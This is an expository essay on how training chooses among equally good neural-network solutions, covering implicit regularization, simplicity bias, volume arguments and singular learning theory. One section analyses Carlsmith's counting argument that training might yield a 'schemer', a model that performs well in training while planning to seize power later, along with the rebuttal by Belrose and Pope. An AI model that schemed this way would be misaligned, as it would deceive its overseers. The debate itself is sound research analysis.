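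Even without the constant, Muon can select a direction that maximizes neither margin if the number of rounds is fixed. Wu and colleagues show that it can recover its ideal preference if the number of rounds grows slowly during training. However, for the logistic loss, inputs of length 1 and the default constant, their main theorem requires a learning rate below about one billionth, which is much too small for practical training. The proof therefore shows that an apparently minor detail of the code can change which solution training selects in the long run, but it gives little information about which solution Muon reaches in an ordinary run.

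Experiments on nonlinear networks confirm that the optimizer matters, but which kind does better varies. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate clusters of points. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible classifier and more accurate under some changes in the data. By contrast, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that Muon can miss structure that would have generalized because it learns all features at an equal rate, whereas stochastic gradient descent learns them one after another, starting with the strongest.

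## Whether implicit regularization is an objective in disguise

The adaptationist can use the results on implicit regularization to make a good reply. If gradient descent on a linear model ends at the perfect fit with the smallest norm, training behaves as if it minimized the training loss plus a tiny penalty on the norm. The solution it reaches is then the best one by this fuller objective, and the other perfect fits only seemed equally good. If every network has such a hidden penalty, the adaptationist can again explain the solution training selects as the optimum of an objective.

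For the reply to work, a hidden penalty must rank solutions that have the same training loss, and an engineer must be able to write it down before training starts. Weight decay meets both requirements.

### Where a hidden penalty exists

The reply works best for the diagonal linear network, where gradient flow reaches the perfect fit with the smallest value of Woodworth and colleagues' function Q. The slope of Q with respect to each effective weight is −4 times the running total of the loss slope for that weight. Training therefore adds multiples of the loss slopes to the slopes of Q, rather than directly to the weights as in ordinary gradient descent, and the effective weights change to match. Theorists call this mirror descent.

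Mirror descent explains why the endpoint minimizes Q. With the single example (2, 1) and the answer 2, the two slopes of Q have the ratio 2 to 1 throughout training. The perfect fits lie on a line with direction (1, −2), so at the endpoint Q changes along that line at a rate proportional to 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Because Q is bowl-shaped, the endpoint is its lowest point on the line. The least-norm result for linear regression is the special case in which Q is half the squared norm.

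Some nonlinear models have a hidden penalty too. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, considered a single unit whose activation function always rises, such as tanh. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, that fit is the one nearest to the starting weights. This happens because only one summed input gives each correct answer, so the perfect fits form the same flat set as in linear regression. Chou and colleagues report that the results on sparse solutions have led to a conjecture that training also favors low-complexity solutions in more realistic networks.

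### The penalty that comes from finite steps

Backward error analysis, a method from numerical mathematics, gives a penalty for any network with a smooth loss. Gradient descent takes finite steps, so it leaves the path of gradient flow on the training loss. The method looks for a slightly different loss whose flow passes closer to the points where the steps land. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated it as

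modified loss = L + (η/4) × (sum of the squared slopes of L)

where η is the learning rate. For instance, the loss w²/2 has slope w. From w = 1, one step with η = 0.1 lands at 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time ends at 0.9048, because the slope shrinks along the way. Flow on the modified loss, which is 1.05 times the original, ends at 0.9003. In general, the error per step falls from the order of η² to the order of η³.

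This penalty can affect where training ends. Barrett and Dherin's simplest model computes abx, with two weights a and b. If the only example maps 1 to 1, every point with ab = 1 fits perfectly. If the loss is half the squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where η is the step size and r = 1 − ab is the remaining error. Infinitely small steps from (2, 0) keep a² − b² at 4 and end at (2.06, 0.49). Steps with η = 0.4 end at about (1.83, 0.55), where the weights are closer to equal and the loss surface is flatter. Both solutions compute the same function, but in networks with more inputs the same effect can change which function the network learns.

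Barrett and Dherin found that larger learning rates were also associated with flatter solutions and higher test accuracy in image classifiers. As a control, they added the squared slopes to the loss explicitly. This also improved test accuracy, which is evidence that the penalty matters apart from other effects of a large learning rate.

However, the penalty does not rank the solutions. All slopes are zero at a minimum, so the penalty is zero there, and (2.06, 0.49) and (1.83, 0.55) tie on the modified loss as they do on the original. In the earlier example with L = (w1 + w2 − 2)², the squared slopes add up to 8L. The modified loss is therefore (1 + 2η)L, which gives equal values to the same points as L, and the learning rate has no effect on where a convergent run ends.

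Barrett and Dherin acknowledge that the two losses share their global minima and that the penalty works by changing the path. In the abx model, the drift toward equal weights stops as r reaches zero, whereas weight decay would keep shrinking the weights after the fit was nearly perfect. The finite-step penalty therefore helps explain how descent selects a solution, but it gives no reason to call that solution better than the others.

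### Mini-batches at a perfect fit

Mini-batches might seem to rescue the reply, because the slopes on a single mini-batch need not be zero at a minimum of the whole loss. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a modified loss for training that uses each example once per pass:

modified loss = L + (η/4) × (average over mini-batches of the squared slopes)

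Here each mini-batch contributes to the penalty the sum of the squared slopes of its own loss. Suppose a network computes w1w2 on the input 1, and the data contain that input twice, with the answers 0 and 2. The average squared error is lowest wherever w1w2 = 1. At those points the slopes for the two examples are equal and opposite. With one example per mini-batch, the penalty there is η(w1² + w2²), which is 2η at (1, 1) and about 100η at (10, 0.1). The penalty therefore favors (1, 1), although both points have the same average error.

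When the network can fit every example perfectly, the penalty is the same for all solutions that do so. At any such solution, each example's cost is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slopes are also zero. The slopes of every mini-batch are therefore zero, and so is the penalty. Smith and colleagues note that the original and modified losses have the same global minima in this case, which is where the question of selection arises most clearly.

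Their formula also describes an average over all orders of the mini-batches, so it cannot explain why two runs that differ only in that order end at different solutions. And it leaves out terms that are small only if the learning rate times the number of mini-batches per pass is small, an assumption they call extreme.

*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the same analysis to the optimizers Adam and RMSProp, and *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to networks whose inputs are graphs. At larger learning rates, training oscillates, and analyzing it requires other tools, such as central flows.

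### Networks without an exact hidden penalty

For linear networks with several full weight matrices, the leading candidates for a hidden penalty were norms, which measure the size of the matrix that the whole network computes. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, describe a small problem in which the network has to complete a matrix with top row (t, 1) and bottom row (1, 0). The three numbers are the training data, so every value of t fits perfectly. The usual matrix norms are smallest at t = 0, but training makes every norm grow without limit.

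The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix is the product of its diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. It is −1 for every perfect fit. Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant of the network's matrix never changes sign under gradient flow if the layers start balanced in size. With common random starting weights, it is positive in half of runs. In those runs, the loss can approach zero only if t grows. When the bottom-right entry is 0.001 away from zero and the two 1s are nearly right, t must be about 1,000 or more in absolute value to keep the determinant positive. Shrinking the starting weights does not prevent this growth, because it leaves the sign of the determinant unchanged.

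As t grows, the matrix gets closer to having rank 1, which means that its rows are multiples of each other. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that training favors low rank rather than a small norm. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, reports similar tendencies in some nonlinear networks. The result rules out norms, but the adaptationist can still propose low rank as the objective. That objective needs a continuous measure of rank, because every exact fit in the example has rank 2.

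Vardi and Shamir proved something stronger about a single ReLU unit that starts with all its weights at zero. In their construction, the training inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with the answers 16, 18 and 0. For any γ of zero or more, the weights (5, −1, s) fit perfectly whenever s is zero or negative. Gradient flow reaches a different one of these solutions for each γ:

| γ | Third weight, s, at the end of training |
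|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

The third example pushes the third weight down until the unit's response to it reaches zero. The ReLU then blocks any further push, so the weight stays where it is. A larger γ lets the weight fall further before it stops.

All four solutions fit all four data sets. If training minimized a fixed penalty among perfect fits, the solutions for γ = 1 and γ = 5 would have equal penalties, because neither penalty could be higher than the other. The same applies to every pair, so all four penalties would be equal. Vardi and Shamir extended this result to all nonzero weights by rotating and rescaling the data. Any penalty consistent with training must therefore be constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

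The least norm is still a good approximation here, since the solution for γ = 5 is only about 0.1% longer than the shortest perfect fit. Vardi and Shamir proved that, from a start at zero, the unit's final weights are never more than twice as long as the shortest perfect fit. That bound can be enough to guarantee good generalization, but it does little to narrow down which solution training selects. In the example, it would allow any third weight from −8.8 to 0.

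A penalty that also depended on the starting weights would escape this proof, since all the runs start at zero. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) extended the argument to such penalties in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, using a network that computes a/(1 + e^(−wx)). They compared two runs with the same starting weights, each trained on a single example. The first example has input 1 and output 1, and the second has input 12.307 and output 1.4. Two settings of (w, a) fit both examples, approximately (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40). Training on the first example leads to the first setting, and training on the second leads to the second. To account for both runs, a penalty that ignores the data would have to rate the two settings equally, even if it depends on the starting weights. But the settings give different outputs for the new input 3,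 1.08 and 1.32.

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, proved a broader result for convex problems, in which the loss surface is bowl-shaped. For every reasonable penalty, they constructed a problem in which stochastic gradient descent ends at one solution even though another has a lower penalty and a loss at least as low. The adaptationist can fairly answer that nobody should expect one penalty to cover all problems, and Razin and Cohen agree that the bias comes from the combination of optimizer and model. The examples with single units are harder to dismiss because the model is fixed and only the data change.

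### Estimating a penalty from training runs

Even if no penalty describes a large network exactly, one could still describe it well enough to be useful. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure such a penalty in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. If a trained network sits at a minimum of the loss plus a penalty, the slopes of the penalty must cancel the slopes of the loss. The researcher chooses a family of penalties, such as λ times the sum of squared weights, and finds the λ that comes closest to canceling the slopes of the loss.

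The method recovered known penalties from deep ReLU networks when the penalties were neither very weak nor very strong. A second version, which compares the steps of training with the path of gradient flow, recovered Barrett and Dherin's penalty with the predicted strength.

The results for dropout were less favorable. Rudoler and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with dropout and estimated the penalty on squared weights that best accounted for dropout's effect. This penalty explained only a small part of the remaining loss slopes. Networks retrained with their estimated penalties instead of dropout did not match the originals' test performance, though a richer family of penalties might do better.

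The version that uses only the finished network also cannot detect a preference among solutions that fit the data perfectly. At a perfect fit the loss slopes are zero, so there is no slope for a penalty to cancel. For a linear model that ended exactly at the least-norm solution (0.8, 0.4), the best estimate of λ would be zero, even though training did favor the solution with the smallest norm.

### Every outcome minimizes something

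Every training run minimizes some function, such as the distance from its final weights, which is zero at those weights and positive everywhere else. Vardi and Shamir mention a similar function that is 0 for the weights that training returns on a given data set and 1 for all others. Zhang and colleagues add that a constant function is consistent with every outcome if we require only that no perfect fit have a lower penalty than the selected one. None of these functions explains why training selected those weights, so a hidden objective has to meet further conditions.

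One condition is that the penalty must not depend on the data. A penalty chosen after a run can always be made to fit that run, whereas Q depends only on the starting weights and applies to every data set. The impossibility results show that this condition is too strict for many nonlinear networks. Vardi and Shamir suggest allowing penalties that depend on the data in some simple way. Linear regression with early stopping has such a penalty, which Rudoler and colleagues take from Ali and colleagues. It depends on the training inputs and the number of steps but not on the answers, so one can calculate it before training.

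The penalty must also predict new runs, so it must exclude most of the alternatives. Dauber and colleagues observe that some implicit bias always exists and propose a test of whether it explains generalization. They consider every solution whose loss and penalty are no higher than those of the solution that training found. If an arbitrary one of these could generalize badly, something other than the penalty must explain why the trained solution generalizes well. They constructed a problem that stochastic gradient descent learns but for which every penalty fails this test, even one tailored to the source of the data. The construction needs at least roughly as many weights as examples, which large networks usually have.

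Finally, a hidden objective should correctly predict the effects of interventions. If a training technique works through a penalty, replacing the technique with the penalty should lead to the same solution, but replacing dropout with its estimated penalty did not.

A penalty that reproduces the original weights on one data set is not necessarily the right one, because several penalties can share a minimum there. For early stopping, Rudoler and colleagues also fitted a simplified penalty that differed from the one derived from theory, and retraining with it reproduced the original weights exactly. Telling such penalties apart requires retraining on changed data as well. Singular learning theory offers another candidate objective, the free energy, which must meet the same conditions.

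### Selection of and selection for

A penalty may correctly predict which solution training selects without being the cause of that selection. In *The Nature of Selection*, Sober illustrates the difference with a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. There is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because only size determines which balls get through. The small balls would still reach the bottom if they were painted red.

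We can test the least-norm result in a similar way by moving the starting point. In the earlier linear example, starting at (0, 1) instead of (0, 0) moves the endpoint from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.4, 1.2), which has twice the squared norm. With weak weight decay, both runs would eventually end near (0.8, 0.4). Weight decay therefore selects for a small norm, while plain gradient descent selects solutions that it can reach from the start by adding multiples of the training inputs. These happen to have the least norm when the start is zero.

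The norm also rises during training, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training minimized it. It starts at zero and, with a small learning rate, increases at every step until the model fits the example. Q does the same in the diagonal network. Training ends at the lowest value compatible with a perfect fit because of the directions of its updates, and nothing in the process pushes the value down.

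Distance from the starting weights correctly predicts both runs, so the adaptationist could use it in place of the norm. But it too fails when the update rule changes. From (0, 0), Adam ends at (0.67, 0.67), which is farther from the start than (0.8, 0.4). A different penalty, the largest absolute weight, fits Adam, but we have to work out how Adam moves the weights to know that this penalty is the right one, so the update rule explains the penalty.

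Q is still a good explanation of a certain kind. We can use it to predict, without simulating the run, how the function that the diagonal network learns will depend on the initialization scale α, and an engineer can change α and get the predicted result. But α appears in Q because it was the size of the starting weights, and the form of Q comes from writing each effective weight as a difference of squares. Saying that the selected solution minimizes Q summarizes the effects of those two choices, neither of which made the network fit its data any better.

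## Simplicity bias and the volume that each kind of solution occupies

A network can compute some functions with far more settings of its weights than others. If the difference is large enough, almost any method of fitting the data will tend to find the functions with the most settings, and the path gradient descent takes may matter little.

### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map that takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. A very small network shows how uneven this map can be. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and an output unit. Each unit adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If the six weights and three constants can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are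 3⁹ = 19,683 settings. They cover all 16 possible functions of two such inputs, but very unequally:

| Function | Settings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 11,458 | 58% |
| Always 1 | 5,100 | 26% |
| Or (at least one input is 1) | 281 | 1.4% |
| Copy the first input | 273 | 1.4% |
| Exclusive or (exactly one input is 1) | 10 | 0.05% |

The constant functions are common because they leave most of the network free to vary. The output unit gives 0 for every input in 12 of its 27 settings, and the hidden units can then have any of their 729 settings. These combinations make up 8,748 of the network settings that produce "always 0". Exclusive or requires all three units to work together, so almost nothing in the network is free to vary.

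Suppose that in the training data, the output is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the functions "or" and "exclusive or" fit. A setting drawn at random from the 291 that fit has a 97% chance of computing "or", which outputs 1 on the new input (1, 1).

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the same effect in a network with seven such inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew up to ten billion random settings and counted how often each function appeared. The most common function has a probability of about 1% on the curve fitted to their counts, and they estimate that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can't measure probabilities below about one in ten billion.

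The common functions were all simple by a standard measure of how well their list of 128 outputs compresses. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this from a bound in algorithmic information theory, which for a function f of complexity K(f) has the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound means that a strongly favored function must be simple, but it does not prove that a network favors any function. The result depends on the measure of simplicity, although several measures gave similar results.

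The favored level of complexity also depends on the network's design. Teney and colleagues (2024) found that most of weight space produces functions of a characteristic complexity that is often, but not always, low (cited in Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*).

### Weakening the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the simplicity bias of random networks to test whether it affects what trained networks learn. Deep networks of tanh units compute complex functions more often when their random weights have a larger spread, because small differences between inputs then grow from layer to layer. The researchers trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs from the seven-input problem and tested them on the rest.

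About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit 64 examples, and a learner that picks one uniformly does no better than chance on the other 64. Networks whose random weights had a standard deviation of 1 did much better on simple targets. Those with a standard deviation of 8 did considerably worse, and both did poorly on very complex targets.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. With the smaller spread, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels this growth and gives every level of complexity a similar total probability. With the larger spread, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this is not enough to offset the number of complex ones.

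Changing the spread also changes where gradient descent starts, and the initialization scale can affect selection by itself. Mingard and colleagues therefore made a prediction that uses nothing about gradient descent:

share of trained networks with complexity K ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))ᵐ

P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity, and m is the number of training examples. The second factor is roughly the chance that such a function fits all m examples. The prediction matched the main pattern in networks trained by a variant of stochastic gradient descent, for several targets and training set sizes. In this small problem, training reached each level of complexity about as often as random drawing would. Mingard and colleagues do not claim that the match is exact, and they allow that gradient descent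 may add useful biases of its own.

### The volume hypothesis and guess-and-check

When weights can take any value in a range, we compare solutions by volume instead of by counting weight settings. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalize well occupy most of the region that fits the training data, and training finds them for this reason. A zero-loss set with fewer dimensions than the weight space has no volume, just as a line has no area. Researchers therefore measure the volume of the region where the loss is below some small value, or where a classifier labels every training example correctly.

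The most direct test is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until they fit the training data. Any tendency to generalize must come from the network and the distribution of the draws. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found that guess-and-check reached test accuracy comparable to stochastic gradient descent with few training examples. They concluded that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not needed to explain generalization.

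Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the close match to a poor choice of starting weights. They fitted 2,000 small image classifiers by each method to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guess-and-check averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images. Stochastic gradient descent averaged 83.6% when the starting weights came from the range −1 to 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiment, but 96.3% with a standard initialization. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its slopes become tiny soon after the network labels every example correctly, and training nearly stops. The scale of the weights does not affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number leaves the predicted classes of these ReLU networks unchanged.

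Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already labeled every training image correctly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy. The better solutions must therefore occupy only a small part of the region with no training errors.

This comparison matches networks on training errors rather than loss, and gradient descent keeps lowering the loss after it has eliminated the errors. An adaptationist could therefore attribute gradient descent's advantage to its lower loss. Peleg and Hein partly address this objection by using a version of the loss that ignores the scale of the weights. After a single pass through the data, the two methods produced networks with similar ranges of this loss, and gradient descent still had better test accuracy when the loss was equal.

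Guess-and-check needs so many tries that these experiments are limited to small training sets. Randomly assigning two labels to 32 images gets them all right about once in 4.3 billion tries, and Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 images. In their experiments, wider networks generalized better under gradient descent but not under guess-and-check. Deeper networks consistently generalized worse under guess-and-check. Under gradient descent, extra depth either made little difference or also made generalization worse, depending on the type of network and the data.

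Depth has the opposite effect in a theoretical model. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues study matrix factorization, in which a network multiplies several weight matrices together to match measurements of an unknown matrix. They prove that guess-and-check falls to chance as the matrices get wider, and approaches perfect generalization as more matrices are multiplied. The second result probably holds because a product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, which helps when the unknown matrix also has low rank. The two proofs assume different distributions of random weights, so the results differ in more than width and depth.

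### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists have methods for estimating volumes far too small to find by random sampling. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such methods in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* to estimate entropy, the logarithm of volume, for each combination of training loss and test performance. In four tasks, the networks that occupied the most volume at a given low training loss generally tested better than those found by stochastic gradient descent. This result bears directly on the choice between equally good solutions because the networks compared have equal training loss. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded in networks 1,000 units wide.

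Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict between these results and Peleg and Hein's. They used image classifiers with roughly 76,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and a version with twice as many weights. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), each of which has ten categories.

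The Wang-Landau algorithm was used to estimate how many weight settings have each pair of training and test accuracies. It keeps a running estimate of the count for every pair and moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. A move to a pair with a higher estimate is accepted with probability equal to the old pair's estimate divided by the new pair's. After every step, the algorithm raises the estimate for the current pair, so common pairs become harder to enter and the walk spreads to rare ones. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. It then repeats the process with smaller increases. The longest run took 645 hours.

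Among settings with no training errors, the counts peak sharply at one test accuracy, so a randomly chosen one would almost certainly score close to it. The table shows how far test accuracy exceeded that value, in percentage points, after full-batch gradient descent.

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
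| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in every row. For the base network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 75.0% for random fits and from 58.7% to 88.5% for gradient descent. The deeper network's gap on MNIST did grow between 300 and 600 images, though its accuracy after gradient descent varied by about five points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the typical fit gets closer to gradient descent's accuracy as the amount of data increases.

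That conclusion is weaker if we compare error rates. On MNIST, random fits of the base network made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. The ratio also rose for the other two MNIST networks. On Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three networks, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so the MNIST results do not clearly show that gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more images.

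The amount of data does not fully explain the earlier conflict either. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for large volumes even though some of their training sets were small, with 40 points in one task and 250 images in another. The studies also differ in network width, in the range of weights they allow, and in whether they compare networks at equal loss or equal training accuracy.

We cannot extrapolate from networks with binary weights trained on 600 images to a language model trained on trillions of words. Such a model never fits its data perfectly, so researchers would have to measure volumes at the loss it reaches. Pakman and colleagues say they did not set out to model large-scale training.

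### When a small network could do the job

For larger networks there is at least a theorem. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network with D layers of W units and draw its weights uniformly from all the settings in a bounded range that fit the data. They prove that if a smaller network with d layers of w units could produce the right answers, the random fit is wrong on a share of new inputs of at most about

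w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the product is 300,000, whereas the large network has about nine million weights.

The proof builds copies of the small network inside the large one. Each copy uses ten units per layer, and negative constants keep the other 990 at zero. The weights leading out of those 990 units can then take any value, so only about 10,000 of the million weights between two layers need to stay near particular values. The copies therefore fill a substantial volume. A setting of the weights that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so with enough examples, such settings that still fit fill much less volume than the copies.

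Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some wrong labels, and they call the learning rule unrealistic. Their guarantee also gets weaker as W grows, so it does not explain why wider networks often generalize better.

### Counting arguments about scheming

Some predictions about advanced AI rest on similar counts. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) sets out a counting argument that training might produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well would help it pursue any of them. More kinds of schemer therefore score well, so we should expect training to select one, other things being equal. Carlsmith himself relies on a looser version, in which the many ways of being a schemer give the possibility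 substantial weight unless there is some reason why training would avoid it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere vastly outnumber functions that fit and generalize, yet trained networks often generalize well. Belrose and Pope trace the error to a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each item on a list without a justification for the choice of list.

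In the two-input network, the odds of each solution depend on what we count. After the three training examples, counting functions gives "or" and "exclusive or" equal chances, while counting settings gives odds of 28 to 1 for "or". If the weights and constants can be only −1 or 1, there are 15 settings for "or" and two for "exclusive or", so the odds fall to 7.5 to 1. Each count is correct, but it predicts the outcome of training only if training is roughly equally likely to select each of the functions or settings counted.

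Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the proper count is over programs or weight settings rather than functions. A network that memorizes its data needs many of its weights to do so, which leaves fewer free to vary, so this count does not predict overfitting. The reply defeats the comparison with overfitting, but defenders of the counting argument must still show that schemers fill more of weight space than other models that score equally well. Carlsmith considers reasons for and against this. A schemer might have a simpler goal, but it would also have to use computation to reason about its training.

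Nobody has measured these volumes, and guess-and-check becomes impractical at a few dozen images. Belrose and Pope's objection is weaker against Carlsmith's looser version of the argument, which does not assume equal probabilities, but how much weight the possibility deserves still depends on the unmeasured volumes. Even measuring them would not settle the question, because gradient descent in Peleg and Hein's networks found solutions far from the typical network that fits the data.

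### Whether volume explains the choice

Volume explains which solution guess-and-check selects. Before any draw, there are 281 settings for "or" and ten for "exclusive or", which makes "or" more probable. Sober accepts this kind of common cause in a contrastive explanation.

For gradient descent, the explanation also requires that training reach functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Mingard and colleagues' results support this premise for their small problem, while Peleg and Hein's results count against it for the problem they studied. The premise fails completely for the linear model with the single example (2, 1) and the answer 2. The settings with a loss below some small value form a strip of constant width around the line of perfect fits, so every solution on the line has the same volume around it, but gradient descent from zero always ends at (0.8, 0.4).

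Pakman and colleagues raise a different objection, that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation of generalization. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the inputs and answers used to test it. If the right answer for (1, 1) changes from 1 to 0, all 281 settings for "or" become bad solutions, although the volumes stay the same. Pakman and colleagues regard simplicity bias as more basic, and think it is why good solutions occupy a large volume when the right answers are themselves simple.

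Simplicity bias avoids this circularity because researchers can measure it in random networks before choosing any training data. The free weights also explain why the volumes differ. Many of the settings for "or" exist because one hidden unit can compute anything without affecting the output. These free weights make "or" easier to find, but they do not improve the fit.

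## Degeneracy in singular learning theory

A zero-loss set usually has no volume, so the volume around a solution depends on how much extra loss we allow. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, studies how fast that volume shrinks as we allow less extra loss. With plenty of data, this rate determines which of the solutions with the same loss a Bayesian learner favors. It is an open question whether the rate also determines which solution gradient descent selects.

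### The local learning coefficient

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w². The loss is below a small tolerance ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). At a tolerance of 0.0001, the second interval is ten times as long as the first (0.2 versus 0.02). At a tolerance of 0.00000001, it is 100 times as long (0.02 versus 0.0002). The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the local learning coefficients of the two minima. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate minimum.

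Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient for any local minimum. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a positive whole number, which is 1 in both examples. Strictly, the loss here is the average over the whole source of the data, though in practice researchers use the training loss.

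If the loss curves upward in all directions in a space of d weights, the coefficient λ is d/2. A direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing to λ. For example, the two-weight loss (w1 + w2 − 2)² is below ε in a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1. The loss rises in the same way from every point on the line of perfect fits, so λ is the same at all of them. It can distinguish between solutions only if the loss rises from them in different ways.

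*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) gives rules for combining the coefficients of different directions. A direction along which the loss rises as w²ᵏ has the coefficient 1/(2k). The coefficients of independent directions add, so w1² + w2⁴ has the coefficient 3/4. Where two valleys cross, as in w1²w2⁴, the smaller coefficient applies, in this case 1/4. Fourth powers arise naturally in networks. If a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, moving both by t changes the output in proportion to t², so a squared error that started at zero rises in proportion to t⁴.

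### Free energy and posterior odds

A Bayesian learner updates a probability distribution over all settings of the weights instead of following a path through weight space. It starts with a probability for each setting, called the prior, and multiplies it by e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the setting's training loss. This requires the loss to be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, averaged over the examples. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior.

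To find the posterior probability of a whole region around a solution, we add up the contributions of its settings. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the total is roughly e^(−nL) times the volume at a tolerance of 1/n. That volume is proportional to n^(−λ) when m is 1. The negative logarithm of the total is the region's free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

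The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. For solutions A and B, the odds of A against B are

odds ≈ n^(λ_B − λ_A) × e^(n(L_B − L_A))

At equal loss and n = 10,000, a learning coefficient lower by 1/4 gives odds of 10,000^(1/4), or 10 to 1, in favor of the more degenerate solution. This formula leaves out constant factors, which hardly matter for the losses w² and w⁴ with a flat prior, where the exact odds are 10.2 to 1. But if the second loss is 10,000w⁴, the odds are about even at n = 10,000 and do not reach 10 to 1 until n is about 100 million.

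The table shows how the odds change if the more degenerate solution also has a slightly higher loss.

| Examples, n | Odds at equal loss | Odds if its loss is higher by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 18 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 × 10⁴² |

For a Bayesian learner, any fixed difference in loss eventually outweighs a difference in the learning coefficient as the sample size n increases, because n grows faster than log n. At n = 10,000, a coefficient lower by 1/4 can make up for a loss that is higher by at most 0.00023, so two solutions' losses must be at least that close for such a difference in the coefficient to decide between them.

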